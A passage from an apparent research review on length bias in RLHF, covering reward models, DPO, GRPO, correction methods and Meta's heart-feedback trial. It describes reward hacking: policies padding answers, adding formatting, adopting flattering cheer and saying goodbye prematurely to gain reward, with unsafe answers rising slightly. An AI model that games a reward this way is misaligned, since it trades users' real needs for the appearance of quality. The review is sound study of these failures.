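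The researchers recorded the reward models' confidence in each comparison over five passes through the data to see how the models learned. Confidence stayed near zero for most comparisons, which suggests that the models learned little from them. When a model was confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, even when people had preferred the shorter one. The models may therefore have learned to use length from a fairly small set of easy comparisons, because they could learn little else.

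A reward model for harmlessness gave slightly lower scores to longer answers (a correlation of about −0.3), and PPO with this reward did not make answers longer. PPO therefore doesn't lengthen answers under every reward, although in some kinds of training the way a program averages its loss can add length.

These experiments used small models and weak reward models, and simulated judges chose the winning answers. A 13B reward model was only slightly more accurate than the 7B one, but this doesn't show how today's much larger models would behave. The 2% figure comes from one training run on one dataset and is not an estimate for RLHF in general.

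Later work supports the basic finding but suggests that a length bias can run in either direction. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes added length as part of the most common form of reward hacking. It also credits Singhal and colleagues with showing that models pad their answers with repeated statements and empty phrases. That overstates the result, since the main experiments measured length and not how much of the text was padding. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model favours wordy answers while newer ones can penalise them.

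### Longer answers without a separate reward model

DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, but it can also make answers much longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used it to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two datasets. The preferred answers were on average slightly longer than the rejected ones in both, at 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 37.9 versus 35.2 in a set of summaries of Reddit posts. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and longer still when the KL penalty was weaker.

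DPO's implicit reward for an answer is β times the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer has become since the start of training. Park and colleagues found that this reward barely correlated with length on answers in the dataset, but that length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers the trained policy had written. They conclude that the length bias appears when the implicit reward is applied to texts unlike those in the training data. A developer who tested the reward only on comparisons like those in the dataset might not notice the bias.

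Part of this correlation, however, may arise because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. The policy tends to choose tokens whose probability has increased, so each extra token in its own answers raises the sum on average. Some correlation with length would therefore appear even if the training data had no length bias. But this effect can't explain why the answers doubled in length.

Park and colleagues also trained models with a correction for length. They added α × (length of preferred answer − length of rejected answer) to the quantity that DPO turns into a probability. If α is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the correction raises the predicted chance of the correct choice from 50% to 73% at the start of training. This leaves the policy less to learn from the pair, so the pair's weight in the update falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If the preferred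 answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73.

Corrected models with a weak KL penalty wrote answers about as long as those of uncorrected models with a strong penalty. GPT-4 preferred the corrected models' answers more often, and the win rate improved by nearly 20% on the conversations and 15% on the summaries. On the conversations, the uncorrected model's answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, while the corrected model kept improving over two passes. This suggests that learning to write more can interfere with learning other things people prefer.

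Singhal and colleagues also tried DPO on their own three datasets. Average length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. These increases were smaller than with PPO. Wang and colleagues cite later work that found similar length shortcuts in DPO when training moved the policy far from its starting point.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents a proof that DPO's optimization is itself sensitive to length. If the proof is right, removing the length bias from preference data would not remove all of the pressure toward longer answers. A modified version of DPO produced answers 10% to 40% shorter and performed better than existing methods.

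### How little bias a reward model needs

The preference data in these experiments favoured longer answers only mildly. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested how little bias in the data is enough to have a large effect, using bold text and lists instead of length. They removed answers with these formats from a set of comparisons, then added a few pairs in which the answers were identical except that the preferred one had the format. The table shows how often reward models trained on this data favoured the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer. An unbiased reward model would do so half the time.

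| Biased pairs added | Favoured bold text | Favoured a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The biased pairs made up 0.70% of the data, or at most about 500 pairs. They had such a large effect partly because only the format could explain the choice in those pairs, and nothing in the rest of the data contradicted it. Length differs in nearly every ordinary comparison, and the shorter answer often wins, so the same share of pairs biased towards length would probably have less effect, though the experiment didn't test this. Still, the result makes it more plausible that a small set of easy comparisons could have taught Singhal and colleagues' reward models to follow length.

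Zhang, Xiong and colleagues then trained policies with these reward models. DPO increased the use of bold text and lists, even with the reward model whose data had no added pairs. PPO and online DPO increased it more. After 20,000 prompts, online DPO produced about as much bias as offline DPO did with 60,000. Putting a phrase in bold is easier than improving an explanation, so a policy that keeps trying new answers is likely to find the formatting first.

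Deleting all the formatted answers removed 57% of the comparisons, still left a slight preference for bold text in the first experiment, and made the reward model less accurate. New preference data may also favour formatting, since the raters in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* slightly favoured lists and headings.

### Scoring one step at a time

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Developers use such models to choose between solutions to math problems or to train a policy to reason. One might expect these models to have less length bias, because a step in a calculation is either valid or not.

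In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a process reward model for length bias by making reasoning steps longer without changing their logic. They either repeated text or had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, reword the steps at greater length. The reward model gave the longer versions higher scores. This is more direct evidence of length bias than a correlation, although a reworded step may also be clearer or more fluent than the original.

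They then trained a second model to estimate how much of each score came from length, and subtracted that estimate and a length penalty from the score. To test the corrected scores, they had Llama-3-70B write 16 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the best score. The table gives the accuracy and average length of the chosen solutions on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Scoring method | MATH500 | GSM-Plus |
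|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 44.8%; 556 | 71.0%; 325 |
| Length penalty alone | 44.8%; 495 | 71.5%; 300 |
| Full correction | 49.2%; 313 | 73.8%; 203 |

The original scores often ranked a long wrong solution above a shorter correct one. The penalty alone gave shorter solutions but hardly improved accuracy, so brevity alone does not explain why the corrected choices were better. When two weaker models wrote the solutions, the full correction raised average accuracy by only about 1 percentage point. Zheng and colleagues also used GRPO to train a small model on the corrected scores, and its answers were more accurate and shorter than with the uncorrected scores.

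Besides length, imbalanced training data can inflate scores. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that process reward models often mark flawed steps as correct because most of the steps in their training data are correct. One overrated step can then raise the score of the whole answer. A longer step might also get a high score because of this bias.

A judge can also be biased against longer reasoning steps. In *LUCID* (2026), the language model GPT-5-mini judged whether reasoning steps were correct and underrated those that contained computations, which tended to be the longest, by about 15 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence about the process reward models they tested, but don't show that every judge of reasoning favours length.

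### Long answers as a sign of uncertainty

A model may also write more because it is uncertain about the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this verbosity compensation and compare it to the way people hesitate. They gave 14 language models questions with correct answers of one to three words and told them to be as concise as possible. Any response of more than three words counted as verbose.

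All 14 models gave verbose responses. Llama 3 70B did so least often, about 14% of the time, while GPT-4o averaged 29%. Some responses repeated the question or added unrequested detail, and others listed several possible answers. For example, when asked which costumes some teenagers in a story had to wear, one model answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when the correct answer was bunny costumes.

Verbose responses had lower recall than concise ones. Recall is the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear in the response, so extra words could not lower the score. On questions about research papers, average recall was 63% for concise responses and 42% for verbose ones. Across all questions, the gap was about 12 percentage points, although verbose responses did better in a few cases.

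The researchers also measured uncertainty in four models and found that it rose with the length of the response. They suggest that when no informative word is clearly the most likely, the model starts with a safer one, such as a word from the question, and then has to keep writing to finish the sentence.

This doesn't show that uncertainty causes wordiness, because hard questions could cause both errors and long answers. The answers were also far shorter than ordinary chatbot replies. Zhang, Das and Zhang did not compare the same models before and after reward training, so the reward could be part of the explanation. If raters give partial credit to a list that might contain the right answer, training will make an uncertain model more likely to write lists.

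Uncertainty could explain why a model writes more for one question than another. It doesn't easily explain why the model's answers to the same WebGPT questions became more than twice as long after PPO in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, unless training also made the model less certain. It also doesn't explain why changing the reward model's training data on Stack made answers shorter.

### Separating the causes

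Longer answers might come from a reward for length, from useful detail that readers want, or from uncertainty. These causes can also act together, and none of the experiments above tests all three at once.

A suitable experiment would train copies of the same model on the same prompts, changing only the reward model. One reward model would be trained on ordinary preference data. The other would also be trained on pairs that differ only in padding, so that padding no longer affects its score but useful detail still does. *One Bias After Another* describes a way to build part of the test, by comparing short and long versions of the same correct mathematics answer.

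The researchers would then need two more tests. They could give the trained models the facts needed for questions the models had been unsure about, and see whether the answers got shorter. They could also ask people to carry out a real task, such as storing cooked rice for a school canteen, using either the full answer or a version cut to the length the model wrote before training. The table shows the results expected under each cause.

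| Main cause of the extra length | With the reward model that ignores padding | When the model has the missing facts | When people use the shortened answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for length | Answers grow much less | Little change | They do as well as before |
| Useful detail | Answers still grow | Little change | They do worse |
| Uncertainty | Answers to hard questions stay long | Answers get shorter | They do about as well as before |

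The task with real people matters most for judging helpfulness, because simulated judges may reward the same extra text that the reward model does. Training another copy of the model with random rewards could show whether the training method lengthens answers by itself.

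## Trials of methods for removing the reward for length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the preference data, strengthening the KL penalty and penalising length, all with mixed results. Researchers have since tried more precise corrections. Some change the preference data or the reward model, some change the score the policy receives, and one trains the policy to follow a length the user states. Most of these corrections shortened answers without reducing AI judges' preference for them, and in several trials the judges preferred the shorter answers.

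### Rewriting the preference data

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini build their pairs, which vary either length or content, from 50,000 comparisons in which the longer answer had won. If A is the longer answer and B the shorter one, the method works like this:

1. GPT-4o-mini rewrites A at about the length of B while keeping its meaning. It also rewrites B at other lengths.
2. A reference reward model scores the new pairs. If it favoured A over B but favours B over the shortened A, length probably explains its first choice.
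3. If more than half of the rewrites reverse the choice, the comparison counts as biased, and the reversed pairs go into the training data with B as the winner.
4. GPT-4o-mini also writes versions of A that have the same length but worse content. The training data includes these pairs with A as the winner.

By this test, 47% of the comparisons were biased. The method produced about 412,000 training pairs, which Kim and colleagues used to retrain a reward model with 3 billion parameters.

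The first step is the weak point, because GPT-4o-mini couldn't fit the six-paragraph rice answer into two sentences without losing something. If it dropped the warning about bacteria and the reward model then favoured the short answer, the new training pair would teach that the warning was worthless. Kim and colleagues left out comparisons with the most extreme differences in length, and used a second model to check that each rewrite had changed only what it was meant to. The check rejected less than 1% of the rewrites, so either GPT-4o-mini was very reliable or the check was lenient.

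One test of the reward model used votes from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The original reward model agreed with those people 25% of the time, and the retrained one 49%. Guessing would give 50%, so the retrained model had stopped favouring length but was not recognising the better answer. It also scored 51% on the first version of RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known better answer, while the original model scored 49%.

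The policy improved more than these scores suggest. Kim and colleagues trained it with PPO, and an AI judge compared its answers with those of Llama 2. It won 28.5% of the comparisons with the original reward model and 32.6% with the retrained one, even though its answers were 45% shorter with the retrained model. Another policy in the same test wrote answers about as short and won only 11.3%, so shortness alone doesn't explain the gain.

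### Separate scores for length and quality

The other policy learned from a rebuilt version of ODIN, a 2024 reward model that gives each answer two scores. ODIN is trained so that the two scores together predict people's choices between answers, while one score closely tracks length and the other, the quality score, is as unrelated to length as possible. Developers then discard the length score and train the policy on the quality score.

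Bu and colleagues tested ODIN on the WebGPT data. The correlation between reward and length was 0.51 with an ordinary reward model and −0.07 with ODIN, but the share of human choices predicted correctly fell from 62.2% to 57.9%. They blame the lower accuracy on ODIN treating length as irrelevant to every question.

Their alternative keeps the length score and adds a third output, which reads the user's prompt and decides how much length should count:

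reward = quality score + weight for this prompt × length score

Suppose the short and long rice answers have equal quality scores, and length scores of 0.2 and 1.2. If the question is "Can I freeze cooked rice?" and length has a weight of 0.1, the long answer scores 0.1 higher. If the question is about a school canteen and the weight is 0.8, it scores 0.8 higher. The reward model learns the weights from the preference data, so nobody has to label questions by how much detail they need.

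This reward model predicted 63.2% of the choices correctly, slightly more than the ordinary one. Its error rate fell between those of the ordinary reward model and ODIN, both when people had chosen the shorter answer (47%, compared with 64% for the ordinary model and 39% for ODIN) and when they had chosen the longer one (30%, compared with 19% and 45%). But with two other base models, it was slightly less accurate than an ordinary reward model (63.3% against 64.5%, and 62.9% against 63.3%), so the gain in accuracy may be specific to the first base model.

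Bu and colleagues also trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of a policy trained on the ordinary reward. The ordinary policy wrote 261 tokens on average. ODIN's policy wrote 206, winning 28% of the comparisons and losing 31%, with the rest tied. The policy with adaptive weights wrote 228, winning 37% and losing 28%. It also won more often than it lost (34% to 26%) on questions where people had chosen the shorter answer, so its lead didn't come only from writing more where people wanted detail.

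### Correcting the scores afterwards

A developer may also want to correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each reward as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias from the average reward of answers with similar lengths:

corrected difference = (reward of A − reward of B) − (average reward at A's length − average reward at B's length)

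In the earlier example, the long rice answer scored 2.0 and the short one 1.2, a difference of 0.8. If answers as long as the first average 1.6 and answers as short as the second average 1.0, length explains 0.6 of the 0.8, and the long answer leads by only 0.2. The predicted chance that raters will choose it then falls from 69% to 55%.

The recommended version fits a smooth curve through the rewards, giving more weight to answers of similar length and less to outliers. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor. The method assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average, so it can remove credit for useful detail, as AlpacaEval's correction can. However, a developer can subtract only part of the estimated bias.

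Huang, Qiu and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench. The best version of the correction raised accuracy by 3.1 points on average, and a plain penalty of 0.001 per character raised it by 2.2. They then used two of the reward models to choose training pairs for DPO. Each model scored five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval and the average number of characters in an answer.

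| Policy and reward model | Before DPO | Original reward | Plain penalty | Correction by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 23.9%; 1,967 | 41.8%; 2,404 | 50.0%; 1,989 | 51.4%; 1,867 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 23.9%; 1,967 | 41.0%; 2,438 | 48.4%; 1,996 | 50.5%; 1,858 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 47.0%; 1,521 | 62.8%; 2,365 | 67.5%; 1,491 | 69.5%; 1,798 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 47.0%; 1,521 | 63.2%; 2,106 | 66.3%; 1,426 | 70.5%; 1,780 |

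The plain penalty achieved about 70% of the average improvement, though it is only a single subtraction. DPO also lowered the policies' average scores on eight other benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and both corrections reduced that loss.

It is hard to choose the size of a plain penalty because reward models use different scales. A penalty of 0.001 per character can be far too large for one and negligible for another. When Huang, Qiu and colleagues used reward models to rank chatbots, the same penalty left one reward model's ranking almost unchanged and made another's agree less with AlpacaEval's ranking (the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.72). Correcting by the average reward avoids this problem because the reward model's own scores determine how much to subtract, so the scores of a reward model with little length bias change little.

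### When the bias isn't a straight line

A plain penalty also assumes that every extra token earns the same unjustified reward. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, checked this by training a small network to predict reward from answer length alone. In their reward model, reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that, the curve was much flatter and in places fell slightly.

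A constant penalty per token can be unfair to long answers if the length bias levels off. If the bias adds 1 point evenly over the first 100 tokens and nothing afterwards, a penalty of 1 point per 100 tokens cancels the bias in answers of 50 and 100 tokens. But it also takes 2 more points from a 300-token answer than from a 100-token one, even though the bias added the same amount to both.

The method, FiMi-RM, uses the curve to retrain the reward model. It starts with ordinary training, which lets the bias develop, and then fits the small network to that bias. In the last stage, training alternates between the two models every eight steps. The small network updates its estimate of the bias, and the reward model learns to predict people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that estimate.

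The table gives the accuracy of reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

| Reward model | All comparisons | People chose the longer answer | People chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Plain penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

Zhao and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy in the middle column is no real loss, because a model that always picked the longer answer would score 100% there. That is fair, but a reward model that had stopped rewarding useful detail could produce the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero.

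Their tests of the policy are more reassuring. After DPO with FiMi-RM's choices, Qwen's answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254, and GPT-4 preferred them to the starting model's answers 67.3% of the time instead of 61.7%. With Gemma 2, length fell from 267 to 189 tokens and the win rate rose from 59.8% to 61.6%. These win rates were not adjusted to favour short answers. Selecting the best of eight answers gave similar results. Zhao and colleagues did not try PPO because of the computing power it requires, so they haven't shown how the reward model performs when a policy is repeatedly updated to increase its score.

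### Penalising length only in right answers

Models trained on mathematics and coding problems with automatic checks tend to reason at great length, and developers often add a penalty to save computing time. A plain penalty creates an easy way to gain reward, since a short wrong answer scores higher than a long wrong one. A common remedy is to apply the penalty only to right answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the simplest formula:

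reward = 1 − γ × length if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

With γ at 0.0001, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens scores 0.8 and one of 4,000 tokens scores 0.6. Wrong answers score 0 at any length, so a model gains nothing by giving up early.

Training can still discourage right answers, however, because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If a group has four right answers, three of 2,000 tokens and one of 4,000, the average reward is 0.75 and the long answer's advantage is about −1.7, so training makes that answer less likely even though it is correct. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply mixing a length penalty with a correctness reward often lowers performance.

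Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found an extreme case when they retested a 2025 method by Arora and Zanette. The method penalises right answers that are long for their group, measuring the excess length in standard deviations. On easy problems a model's answers are all about the same length, so the standard deviation is close to zero and a few extra tokens bring a large penalty. On MATH500, a set of mostly easier problems, a small model trained this way scored 76.0% or 60.5%, depending on the size of the penalty, compared with 87.2% for plain GRPO. On AIME 2024, a hard competition, it scored no lower than plain GRPO. In one example, when asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, the model wrote one garbled line of reasoning and gave the wrong answer.

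Other methods adjust the penalty during training. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) increases it while accuracy holds up and relaxes it when answers become too short. This more than halved the tokens used on mathematics problems while keeping accuracy comparable, and avoided the collapse in training that a fixed penalty can cause. *LEASH* (2026) sets a target length, then strengthens the penalty when answers exceed the target and weakens it when they fall below. Reasoning became 60% shorter on average across mathematics, coding and instruction following, and performance remained competitive. Both results mainly concern the length of a model's reasoning, which users may never read.

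### Multiplying the reward instead of subtracting from it

Ordinary conversation has no clear point at which an answer becomes right, so a designer can't easily limit the length penalty to right answers. Li and colleagues tried applying it only to answers whose reward exceeded a threshold. Every threshold they tested gave lower rewards than plain GRPO, and the answers became shorter than they had been before training.

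Their own method, group relative reward rescaling (GR3), multiplies the reward by a factor that gets smaller as the answer gets longer:

new reward = reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

With α at 0.33, an answer of half the average length keeps 86% of its reward, one of average length keeps 75%, and one of twice the average keeps 60%. The method compares an answer's length with that of other answers to the same prompt, so questions that need long answers don't bring a heavier penalty.

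Suppose a good answer earns 0.9 and a poor one 0.1. Cutting the good answer from twice the average length to half raises its new reward from 0.54 to 0.77. The same cut raises the poor answer's reward only from 0.06 to 0.09, so the policy can gain much more by improving the poor answer than by shortening it. If the designer instead subtracts 0.6 × length / average length from the original reward, the cut raises both rewards by 0.9. A poor answer of half the average length then scores −0.2 and a good one of twice the average scores −0.3, so training favours the poor one.

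Li and colleagues also show this algebraically. Let R be the original reward, S the length factor, and R̄ and S̄ their averages in the group. GRPO compares each answer with the group's average, and the two kinds of correction give these differences:

- Adding λ × S: (R − R̄) + λ(S − S̄)
- Multiplying by S: R(S − S̄) + S̄(R − R̄) − covariance of R and S

An added length term has the same weight λ for every answer, but multiplying the task reward R by the term gives it weight R, so length matters most for answers that are already good. In Li and colleagues' experiments, adding the term quickly shortened answers and led to worse task rewards at every strength they tried, while multiplying did not.

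The method works as intended only for rewards of zero or more. Longer answers get a smaller factor, which would bring a reward of −1 closer to zero and so favour length. Adding 5 to every reward, which makes no difference in plain GRPO, would also make length matter much more. Li and colleagues avoid both problems by converting the reward model's scores to values between 0 and 1, based on how far each answer scores above or below a reference answer.

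They choose α in a short trial at the start of training, looking for the strongest penalty that almost always keeps an answer with the group's highest reward and average length above the group's average reward. No penalty can keep every good answer above average, because when nearly all the answers earn the highest reward, some of those must fall below it. When all the answers earn the highest reward, the method leaves the group out of training.

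Li and colleagues tested GR3 on conversation by training two Qwen3 models with and without the length factor, using the same reward model. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval both use AI judges, but only the AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length. Each cell gives the score and the average number of tokens.

| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2; 1,171 | 50.2; 778 |
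| Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO | 90.6; 2,343 | 53.5; 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8; 1,178 | 55.8; 765 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6; 1,139 | 40.1; 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO | 85.8; 2,374 | 33.9; 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9; 1,377 | 44.1; 859 |

On Arena-Hard, GR3 raised the 8B model's score by 15.6 points with almost no change in length. Plain GRPO raised it by 13.4 points but doubled the length, so GR3's main contribution was shorter responses, not a higher score. The extra text under plain GRPO was mostly unnecessary, at least for this judge. Results can also depend heavily on the measure. Plain GRPO raised the 4B model's Arena-Hard score by 19 points but lowered its length-controlled score by 6.

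Li and colleagues set α to 0.00133 for these conversations, a penalty so small that an answer of twice the average length earned only about 0.13% less than one of average length. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably magnified this difference once most answers scored close to 1, which would also explain why answers got longer early in training and then shorter. When nearly all rewards are close to 1, multiplying by the factor is almost the same as subtracting a tiny penalty, so part of GR3's success may come from the size of the penalty.

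With α set to 0.33 for mathematics, a 7B model trained with GR3 scored 60.1% on AIME 2024 using 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% using 11,079 tokens for plain GRPO. On one coding benchmark, it scored slightly lower than plain GRPO (41.6% against 42.4%) but used 32% fewer tokens.

### Letting the user set the length

In all these methods, the developer or the reward model determines how long an answer should be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, argues that many requests have no single right length, since someone reading on a phone may want three sentences and someone at a desk may want a page. The researchers therefore trained models to follow instructions such as "Answer in 50 words or less".

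The researchers made the training data from ordinary comparisons. Suppose raters preferred a 90-word answer to a 30-word one. The method creates two new comparisons. In one, the prompt sets a limit of 100 words, which both answers meet, so the long answer still wins. In the other, the limit is a random number between 30 and 90, and the short answer wins because the long one breaks the limit. If raters had preferred the short answer, it would win both. The researchers then used DPO to train Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on the original and new comparisons together, so the models also learned to answer when there is no limit.

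The models of 2024 needed training to follow length limits. One trial added a limit to each of 802 AlpacaEval prompts, set to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 37%, and Llama 3 70B 10%. In comparisons between models, an answer over the limit lost automatically, and an AI judge decided the rest without seeing the limit. Models trained to follow length limits exceeded them less often than existing models and won more comparisons.

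The main risk is that a model can obey a length limit but leave out the advice the user asked for, as one of the researchers' own examples shows. When a user asks for help with their handwriting, the trained model writes 456 words without a limit and gives several tips in 70 words with a limit of 80. With a limit of 20 words, it replies, "Yes, I'd be happy to help you improve your handwriting skills!" Users also have to know how much space a useful answer needs, and someone who doesn't know that rice can carry dangerous bacteria won't know to leave room for the warning.

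### Comparing the results

The table compares each method with ordinary training on the same model, except in the last row.

| Method | What it needs | Test | Length | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten comparisons | About 412,000 new pairs and a retrained reward model | PPO, 3B model; AI judge | 45% shorter | Win rate up from 28.5% to 32.6% |
| ODIN | A reward model with two scores | PPO, 7B model; AI judge | 21% shorter | Won 28%, lost 31% |
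| Adaptive weight for length | A reward model with three outputs | PPO, 7B model; AI judge | 13% shorter | Won 37%, lost 28% |
| Plain penalty | A suitable penalty size | DPO, 8B and 9B models; AI judge | 17% to 37% shorter | Length-controlled win rate up 3 to 8 points |
| Correction by average reward | A set of scored answers | DPO, 8B and 9B models; AI judge | 15% to 24% shorter | Length-controlled win rate up 7 to 10 points |
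| FiMi-RM | A retrained reward model and a small extra network | DPO, 7B and 9B models; AI judge | 29% to 31% shorter | Win rate up 2 to 6 points |
| Penalty on right answers only (Arora and Zanette) | Automatic checking | GRPO, small model; MATH500 | 77% to 78% shorter | Accuracy down 11 to 27 points |
| GR3 | Rewards of zero or more, and a trial to set α | GRPO, 4B and 8B models; AI judge | 42% to 50% shorter | Arena-Hard score up 0 to 2 points |
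| Training on stated limits | A limit from the user or the application | DPO, Llama 2 and 3; AI judge | Fewer answers over the limit | More wins than existing models when the limit counts |

An AI judge assessed quality in every trial on conversation. Since such judges tend to favour longer answers, the results are most convincing when shorter answers won more often without any adjustment for length. Rewritten comparisons, adaptive weights and FiMi-RM all achieved this, and GR3 did at least as well as plain GRPO with about half the text. The evidence for correcting by average reward is a little weaker because its win rates include an adjustment for length.

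These trials are a poor guide to which method is best. They used different models, data and opponents, and each research group ran its competitors' methods itself. ODIN's policy won far fewer comparisons than the ordinary policy in Kim and colleagues' test, roughly tied with it in Bu and colleagues', and did slightly better in Zhao and colleagues'.

None of the trials asked people to use the answers. If a canteen cook asks a question, for example, an AI judge may not detect that a shorter answer omits the one detail the cook needs.

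## Evidence from chatbots in public use

In the trials above, AI judges scored most of the shorter answers, and simulated users scored most of the collaborative ones. Real users can also supply a reward by pressing the heart and thumb buttons in a chat window. They know what they wanted from an answer, while a paid rater has to guess. But most users never press the buttons, and those who do may be rewarding an answer for being pleasant. Meta and OpenAI have both described the results of training on such reactions, and OpenAI has also described how rewarding a playful style changed answers to people who had not asked for it.

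### Meta's reward for hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to leave a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta turned these hearts into a reward. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so the researchers built a training set of a million answers in which one in ten had a heart. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict the chance of a heart from the answer and up to ten turns of earlier conversation.

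An ordinary reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, so the preference for one answer can't be due to a difference in prompts. Hearts come from separate conversations. If people tend to leave a heart at the end of a good chat, the reward model may learn to score the chatbot's goodbyes highly. When Han and colleagues trained without pairs on Anthropic's helpfulness data, accuracy fell by only about 3%. However, they made the separate examples by splitting up pairs, so each label still came from comparing two answers to the same prompt, and the test didn't reproduce the problem with goodbyes.

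Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to come back. People whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of using the chatbot in the second week, after adjusting for some measures of first-day use. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. This doesn't show that earning a heart makes anyone return, since people who like chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

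The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three were trained with a weight of 0.7 on the helpfulness reward and 0.3 on the safety reward, but the weight on hearts differed: 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the model generated four answers and training reinforced the best one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Meta then assigned users at random to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

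| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in answer length | – | +1% | −2% |

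Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight (95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%) and by 28% with the larger one (19% to 37%). These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The larger increase is still very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small in absolute terms, at about one more heart for every 3,600 answers. If the link between hearts and return visits were entirely causal, an increase of that size would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

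Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a better idea of the size by converting differences in the helpfulness reward model's scores into predicted preferences. At a difference of 0.25 points, raters are predicted to prefer the version without hearts about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the smaller weight. The reward model may have its own biases, and the researchers did not ask users whether the answers had become less useful.

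In Meta's data, answers that scored well on hearts also tended to score well on helpfulness, so the loss doesn't have to mean that the two conflict. The researchers suggest that training can improve a model only so much, so gains in hearts leave less room for gains in helpfulness. Hearts conflict more directly with safety, because people rarely leave a heart on a refusal, even a justified one. Removing some such refusals from the training data barely helped. Meta relied on the safety reward to correct the problem, but unsafe answers still rose by more than a percentage point with either weight.

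The researchers read answers, measured their tone with a separate program, and counted phrases. They found that the answers had become more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. When a user said thank you, the reply changed from wishing them a good day to wishing them a blessed day full of joy, love and positivity. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The hearts reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so the researchers considered it useful only for improving tone.

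The versions trained on hearts also tended to close conversations too early. The one with the smaller weight answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been, and the one with the larger weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to earn a heart, and unpaired examples make this kind of false credit possible. But the share of answers containing "bye" rose by only about 2 percentage points. At twice the usual rate of hearts, those answers would account for about 2 points of the 28% increase. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, including farewells that don't use the word.

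Answer length hardly changed, as the researchers intended. Before training the policy, they checked that the hearts reward model's scores had little correlation with length (0.10). A developer can therefore keep answers from getting longer and still get text that the user doesn't need. The reward also didn't encourage people to stay in the chat. Both versions trained on hearts ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the version trained without them. Some of the dropped questions, such as "How can I help you further?", weren't useful.

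Han and colleagues suggest rewarding an answer's chance of getting a heart only when the answer also scores well for helpfulness, similar to penalising length only in correct answers. This would let a model say goodbye to a user who is leaving but discourage it from saying goodbye to one who has just arrived. They had not tried this, and instead limited the problem by giving the heart reward a smaller weight.

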